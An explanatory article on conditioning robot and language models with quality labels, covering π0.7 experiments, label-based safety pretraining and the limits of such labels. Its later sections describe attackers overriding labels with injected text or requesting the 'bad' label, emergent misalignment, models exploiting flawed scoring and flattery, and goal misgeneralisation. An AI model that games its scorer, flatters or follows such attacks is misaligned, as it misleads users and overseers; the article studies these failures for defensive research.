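Developers of robot models usually select good demonstrations and discard the rest. Ai and colleagues also wanted to use failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and recordings of earlier models at work. They argue that this mixture needs labels, because a model trained on it without them averages over different ways of doing a task and does it badly.

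If some people fold a shirt's sleeves first and others start by folding it in half, the average of the two movements may not fold the shirt. Flow matching can represent both movements without blending them, so averaging is probably only part of the problem. A model without labels would still choose good and bad movements about as often as they occur in the recordings. Requesting quality 5 makes the model more likely to choose movements that were common in good episodes.

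The clearest test had the robot fold T-shirts and shorts. Ai and colleagues ranked the human demonstrations by speed and quality of the fold, and made four data sets from the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of them. They trained two models on each set, one with metadata and one without. The models with metadata kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without metadata, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse.

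So the poorer demonstrations contained useful information that filtering would have removed. This differs from the 2026 comparison on three other VLAs, where filtering sometimes beat conditioning. But one task is weak evidence for a general rule, and the size of the gain is unclear because the paper shows most of its results as bar charts without printed values.

A second test covered the four tasks that Physical Intelligence had used for RECAP: two kinds of laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. Removing the metadata lowered performance on all four, with the largest drop in throughput.

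Both experiments compare models trained with and without labels. Neither measures what the robot does when the speed label is set to a slow value or the quality label is set to 2. RePO-VLA does run this kind of test with its own label, on the towel task. The π0.7 experiments give good evidence that the labels help the robot perform well, but they don't measure tracking error. An operator who wanted a robot to work at half speed near a child would have to test whether the speed label could do it.

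### One model against the specialists

Physical Intelligence had used reinforcement learning to train a separate version of π\*0.6 for each RECAP task. The single π0.7 model had about the same success rates as these specialists without further training on individual tasks. Its throughput was higher than theirs on boxes and on the harder kind of laundry.

However, π0.7 learned partly from the specialists. Its training data include the episodes that π\*0.6 recorded during reinforcement learning, and Ai and colleagues describe the result as a kind of distillation. When they left out all episodes recorded by models, performance fell on all four tasks. The labels let one model learn what several specialists had learned, but the specialists still had to be trained first.

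π0.7 closely matched versions of the earlier π0.6 that Ai and colleagues had fine-tuned on demonstrations of a single task, such as making a peanut butter sandwich, slicing a zucchini or replacing a bin bag. It also matched or beat specialists on tasks that need memory, such as putting three mugs on a coffee machine in turn without repeating one.

### Instructions that go against the recordings

If the robot in the training data always does the same thing in a given scene, a policy can learn to ignore the text and still fit the data perfectly. Two tests check for this. In the recordings of clearing a table, rubbish always goes into the bin and dishes go into a tub. One test instructed the robot to do the reverse, putting the seven dishes and utensils in the bin and the five pieces of rubbish in the tub. A robot that repeated the recorded behaviour would score 0 out of 12.

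In the other test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, but the researchers had collected recordings only of food being moved the other way. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests. On the microwave test, however, it needed the generated images as well as the text to overcome the direction it had learned. That test's scoring is also generous, because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors and only two are for moving the plate.

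Tests with unusual wording gave a similar result. All three models could follow plain instructions such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 was clearly better when the instruction referred to an object someone would use to eat soup, or to the fruit on the largest plate. Generated images improved its performance further.

The broadest test had 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in a row, set in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. π0.7 again did much better than its predecessors, measured by the share of individual instructions the robot followed. This measure is more lenient than counting completed series, because a robot that follows each instruction 90% of the time would complete a series of six only about 53% of the time if its errors were independent.

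These comparisons show that π0.7 follows text better than the older models, but they don't establish that the richer prompt is the reason. π0.7 also had more varied data and a visual memory that the standard π0.6 lacked. The comparison with and without generated images better isolates the effect of the prompt, since it uses the same model in both cases.

### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

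Ai and colleagues also tested tasks on robots that had never performed them in the training data. When the robots differed only slightly, older models also did well. For example, π0.6 did well when the recordings came from a pair of large industrial UR5e arms and the test used a smaller two-armed robot. π0.7 did better than the older models when the robots differed more. In the recordings of one task, two small arms put shirts in a bag, one holding the bag open while the other filled it. With π0.7, a single UR5e arm, which has a longer reach, did the task by lifting the shirts in from above.

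The hardest transfer was folding a T-shirt with two UR5e arms, which are heavy and difficult to control precisely. The researchers had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. People who fold with the smaller robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one, and they got no warm-up.

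| | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with generated images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The operators made 30 attempts in total, which is too few to detect a modest difference, and 80.6% does not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 30. The operators would probably also have improved with a few more tries. Still, 80% is a striking result for a robot with no examples of the task. The result depended partly on the prompt, since folding improved significantly when the model received generated images.

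The experiments provide no such evidence for the control-mode label. Ai and colleagues compared joint and gripper control only on their older models. They found little difference and used joint control for the transfer tests.

### New tasks and the air fryer

The robot could do some short tasks from a single instruction, although nobody had recorded data for them. It pressed down the plunger of a coffee press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped a pair of headphones and spun a desk fan. Generated images made little difference on these tasks, but variety in the training data mattered. Removing the 20% of the robot data with the most diverse tasks lowered performance substantially, while removing a random 20% did much less harm.

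This approach did not work for longer new tasks. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it through steps such as "open the air fryer". Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel, and generated images helped further. The older models did very poorly at all three tasks, even with coaching.

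Coaching makes the problem much easier because a person supplies every intermediate point, and the policy only has to perform one short step at a time. In stitching, the policy has to find out without this help that the way from A to C leads through B. Ai and colleagues then automated the coach by training a second model on the recorded instructions to produce the next subtask from the camera images. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a person, and the researchers had recorded no new movements. But someone still had to coach the robot through each task several times first.

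How new these tasks were is debatable. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two training episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with clips from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company considers these quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that a robot arm in the DROID footage opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task with another object.

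Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks are new. They answer that compositional generalisation means recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same either way. That is fair for a task that has already worked, but less helpful to an operator with a different appliance, who can't tell beforehand whether the data contain a similar clip.

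The wording of the instructions also matters a great deal. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, recalls an early air fryer experiment with a success rate of 5%. The rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) attributes the rise to human guidance, but Shi blames the low initial rate on poor prompt engineering.

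Either way, the text greatly affected what the robot did. The team reached 95% by revising the instructions for that one task, so an operator should not expect that figure on the first attempt. BusinessGhana also quotes Sergey Levine, a co-founder, as saying that nobody can simply tell the robot to make some toast.

Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Apart from the shirt-folding test against human operators, they compare π0.7 only with the company's own models, because robotics has no standard benchmark for such tests.

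### After the release

In October 2026, π0.7 was still the newest named model on Physical Intelligence's list of publications. That month the company began offering its latest models to outside developers, as its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes. Early users included makers of autonomous wheel loaders and kitchen robots. One early user, Almond, had a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of metal parts after four days of work with the service.

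Besides using prompts, these users collected demonstrations of their own task, fine-tuned a model on them, tested it on the robot and used its failures to decide what to record next. The company presents the results as short examples without success rates, so they add little evidence about how reliably a prompt steers the robot in a new setting.

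## Quality labels in language models and the safety argument

A language model is also a policy trained on recorded behaviour. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the recordings are documents that people wrote, some of which contain insults, private addresses or bad code. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) adapted the Decision Transformer's method to text, aiming for a model that learns from this material without reproducing it.

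### A label on every sentence

The method has four steps:

1. A program splits each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and scores each one automatically.
2. It puts a "good" marker in front of each segment whose score passes a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. About 1% of segments get no marker.
3. The model learns to predict the next token in all of this text, markers included.
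4. At deployment, the program starts the text with the good marker and stops the model from generating the bad one.

The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as names and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, both very small by current standards.

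On the first task, the average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with labels. The labelled models also predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than ordinary models did, but they did worse on HumanEval, a test of writing working code.

An alternative to labels is to delete the bad text. Korbak and colleagues discarded documents with poor average scores and repeated the others to keep the amount of training equal. Filtering did better than labels on code style. But on personal information and code style, it moved the model's output furthest from GPT-3's, and the researchers used closeness to GPT-3 as a measure of general ability. That measure is questionable for code, because the filtered model was the only one to match ordinary training on HumanEval when allowed 100 attempts per problem. Advantage-weighted regression lowered the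 scores only slightly and greatly reduced the model's ability.

Models did better when the labels were present from the start of training. On personal information, where a lower score is better, the model scored 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. The researchers also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output and improve them over ten rounds. The model with labels throughout took ten rounds to become as bad on personal information as the late-labelled model was after one. But its score was still rising after the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker would probably have got further.

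### Quark and SteerLM

A year earlier, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had used labels to correct a model that was already trained. The method generates text with the model, sorts it into five equal groups by score, and trains the model on every group with a label for its rank. It then generates new text using the top label, adds that text to the pool and repeats, much as RECAP later did with robots. A penalty keeps the model close to the original.

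Quark reduced the chance that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO. Human raters judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons on these prompts, and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On story-writing prompts, they preferred Quark by 15% to 8%.

SteerLM replaced the single label with several numerical ones. In the version that *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, one model learns to predict ratings from 0 to 4 for several attributes and then annotates a collection of responses. A language model then learns to write responses with given ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that nothing in this training makes the responses match the requested ratings, which is the same tracking error that the Decision Transformer has. To fix this, it uses Bayes' rule to derive the correct conditioned distribution, samples responses, and trains the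 model towards that distribution.

### Labels in larger models

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used labels to improve ability instead of safety. A judge model rated each document for qualities such as expertise and factual accuracy, and each document then began with one of five labels, from "low" to "high". A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with labels only on the mathematics and code documents, averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 without labels. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 35.8 to 50.2.

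Two checks suggest that the label itself matters. The ordinary model could also use the label text as a prompt, so the gain didn't come from the wording. In further training on mathematics and code, the labelled model did about as well as the ordinary one when it received no label. One reason may be that labels help a model use its capacity well. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a token marking "junk" documents had this effect.

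The labels also helped a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. It gained 10.3 points on HumanEval but lost 4.7 on another coding test. The gains were only 1 or 2 points in the final stage of training, where people had selected the data carefully and quality varied less. Cui and colleagues compared training with labels to training without them, so we can't tell from their results whether filtering would have worked as well.

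In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on text in which a warning tag appeared at 5% of positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. To avoid harmful text while the model writes, a search procedure checks how likely the model thinks the tag is to come next after each candidate continuation. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

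The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the researchers fine-tuned each model on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6 |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0 |
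| The same, plus the warning tag | about 8 |

When the tag appeared only in fine-tuning, the figure was about 30%, which agrees with Korbak's finding that labels work better when used from the start of training. Training on only the safest text was worse than no intervention. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

#### A separate input for the label

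In all these systems, the label is text among other text, and the rest of the text can weaken its effect. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, start from a model without labels, which has to guess what kind of document it is continuing:

$$p(x_t \mid \text{text}) = \sum_f p(x_t \mid \text{text}, f)\,p(f \mid \text{text}).$$

Here f might be "encyclopedia" or "internet forum". Whoever writes the text controls the guess p(f | text), so a few forum-like sentences can make the model write in forum style. A label supplies f directly, but an attacker can still add text that contradicts it.

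Their 3-billion-parameter model therefore receives its labels through a separate network, which the part that generates text can read from but can't change. The labels cover 844 features of the upcoming passage, each marked as present, absent or unspecified. The researchers also spliced together pieces of different documents, so that the earlier text was less useful for predicting what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

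They tested it by asking for a concept to appear in the answers and letting an attacker add text to suppress that concept. The model kept 92% of the concept's strength. Two stronger open models that received the request in their prompt kept 26% and 19%, and a model fine-tuned with SteerLM-style labels kept 73%. These results show that the control resists interference, but they don't show that it prevents harm, because the concepts were not specifically about safety. An attacker who could write directly into the model's internal layers removed most of the effect.

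### A limit on how far a label can move behaviour

The case for conditioning as a safety method rests on a short calculation. Let p be the share of recorded responses to a prompt x that carry the label z. The reweighting formula gives

$$\pi(y|x,z) = \beta(y|x)\,\frac{P(z|x,y)}{p} \;\le\; \frac{\beta(y|x)}{p},$$

because the probability P(z|x, y) can't exceed 1. Adding up all the responses y that count as harmful gives

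$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, z) \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{harm} \mid x)}{p}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 recorded responses are harmful (0.1%) and 1,000 carry the quality label (1%). In the worst case, all 100 harmful responses carry the label, and a model asked for the label causes harm in 10% of its outputs. If only ten of them carry it, the rate is 1%. If only one does, the rate is 0.1%, the same as in the data. A label this rare therefore makes the model safer than its data only if fewer than one in a hundred harmful responses carry it. A label that 90% of responses carry can raise the rate of harm by at most about 11%, from 0.1% to 0.11%, however badly the scorer assigns it.

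The limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the label's designers never thought of. A program that searches for the highest-scoring response has no such limit, since it might always pick a response that occurs only once in a billion recordings.

Jessica Taylor used the same reasoning in a design called the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). One example there is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions an ordinary trader might take by expected profit, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. This is conditioning on the label "in the top q", with p = q. If ordinary traders cause $50 of damage a day on average, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes at most $5,000 a day on average. Taylor proved that no other policy with the same guarantee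 for every possible kind of damage has a higher expected profit.

The limit applies equally to good behaviour. If one recorded answer in a million is brilliant, conditioning on a label that covers 1% of the data can raise that to at most one in 10,000. A rarer label allows more improvement and more harm. The label's share of the data, p, is also the coverage in Brandfonbrener's theorem, so conditioning on a rare label weakens both this limit and the theorem's guarantee.

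### When the limit fails

The limit can fail when the environment involves chance. Suppose that on half of all days the roads are clear and every courier arrives on time. On the other half there is a traffic jam, and only the 1% of couriers who ride on the pavement arrive on time. Then 50.5% of all deliveries are on time, and couriers ride on the pavement on 0.5% of days. Applied to the whole day, the limit suggests that a policy asked to be on time will ride on the pavement on at most 1% of days. In fact it will do so on every day with a jam, which is half of them. Once the jam has formed, only 1% of the recordings end on time, so the limit calculated from that point allows any rate of riding on the pavement.

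This problem doesn't arise when a model writes a whole response by itself, because no outside event intervenes. It returns when the model talks to people or uses software tools.

Conditioning on the label repeatedly also loosens the limit. If the program conditions on the good label before each of 20 sentences, and 90% of sentences qualify each time, the factor can grow from 1.1 to about 8. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% on two successive days could make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely. Guidance with a weight w can also raise the factor, from 1/p to as much as 1/pʷ. For a label on 10% of the data, a weight of 2 can raise it from 10 to as much as 100.

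The calculation also assumes that the network has learned the recorded probabilities exactly. A network can easily misjudge the probability of harmful behaviour that makes up 0.1% of the data. It can also produce text that nobody wrote, for which the limit should be zero. A data set of ordinary size is too small to confirm that a network gets such low probabilities right.

Finally, p depends on the prompt, so an attacker can look for prompts that are often followed by harmful text in the data. If half the recorded continuations are harmful and half are labelled good, the limit is 100%, and the protection comes entirely from the label's accuracy. For a prompt unlike anything in the data, neither share is meaningful, and the output depends on how the network generalises.

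### Asking for the bad label

Training on all the data also teaches the model the behaviour marked as bad, and anyone who controls the label can request it. By the same calculation, if 5% of the data is marked bad, asking for that label can make harmful text up to 20 times as common. This objection applies to every signal in the earlier sections. An operator can set a robot's cost limit too high or ask a simulated driver to cause collisions, and the policy cannot distinguish a legitimate request from a malicious one.

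A company that runs the model on its own servers can set the label itself and prevent users from changing it. This doesn't work once the model's weights are public, because anyone can then insert the "bad" label or retrain the model.

Deleting dangerous material gives stronger protection in that case. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data token by token, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their models scored near chance on medical exams and kept their other abilities. Restoring the medical ability took 13 times as much retraining data as restoring it after a leading method for making a trained model forget.

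After the same training to refuse medical questions, the filtered models also refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model. This seems to conflict with the poor result for training on only the safest text. Rathi and Radford explain that a model can easily recognise a whole subject that was missing from its training data, while toxic text uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Filtering may therefore suit dangerous knowledge, and labels may suit rude or low-quality text. For knowledge that is both useful and dangerous, they suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one.

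Learning bad behaviour can even help a model avoid it. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to such training data and left it out at deployment. The general misbehaviour almost disappeared, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction works like a bad label, since it explains the behaviour in a way that no longer applies once the instruction is removed. Restoring the instruction can presumably bring back much of the misbehaviour.

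### Labels that reward the wrong thing

If a scorer systematically approves some bad answers, a model asked for approved answers will produce more of them. Suppose that 2% of recorded answers are excellent, 1% are wrong but persuasive, and the scorer approves exactly these 3%. The model will then give wrong but persuasive answers a third of the time, about 33 times as often as they appear in the data. This increase reaches the limit of 1/p, where p is the share of answers approved. A program that searched for the highest score could do worse and produce only persuasive errors.

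Korbak's toxicity experiment can't detect this problem because the same classifier labelled the data and graded the output, as with SCIQL's style labels. Cui and colleagues, who also tried written critiques as labels, report a milder mismatch. The critiques raised the HumanEval score by 10.2 points but lowered the score on another coding test by 2.1. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to a judge that rated general writing quality instead of the correctness of code.

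### Following the wrong cue

Even with accurate labels, the model may learn to follow some other feature that occurred alongside them. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that also fitted the training data. For example, if every text marked "good" was also formal, a model can fit its training data perfectly by treating the marker as a request for formality. It might then answer a dangerous question in polite, formal prose.

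The limit does not protect against this. The two interpretations produce the same text as long as politeness and harmlessness occur together, and when one occurs without the other, the prompt is outside the data. The small Decision Transformers that went up regardless of their goal had a related fault, because the right action in their training data happened to match the starting position.

If developers know the misleading cue, they can weaken it. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructing a model to misbehave during training made it rely less on spurious cues afterwards, and reduced flattery and the exploitation of flawed scoring. Instructions tended to work best if they already produced the unwanted behaviour in the original model. Developers can know less about the cue if they splice documents as Castillo and colleagues do, because splicing breaks many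 of the links between earlier text and the label at once. Splicing can't separate a label from a cue inside the labelled passage, such as formality. Separating those requires training data that includes informal text marked "good" and formal text marked "bad".
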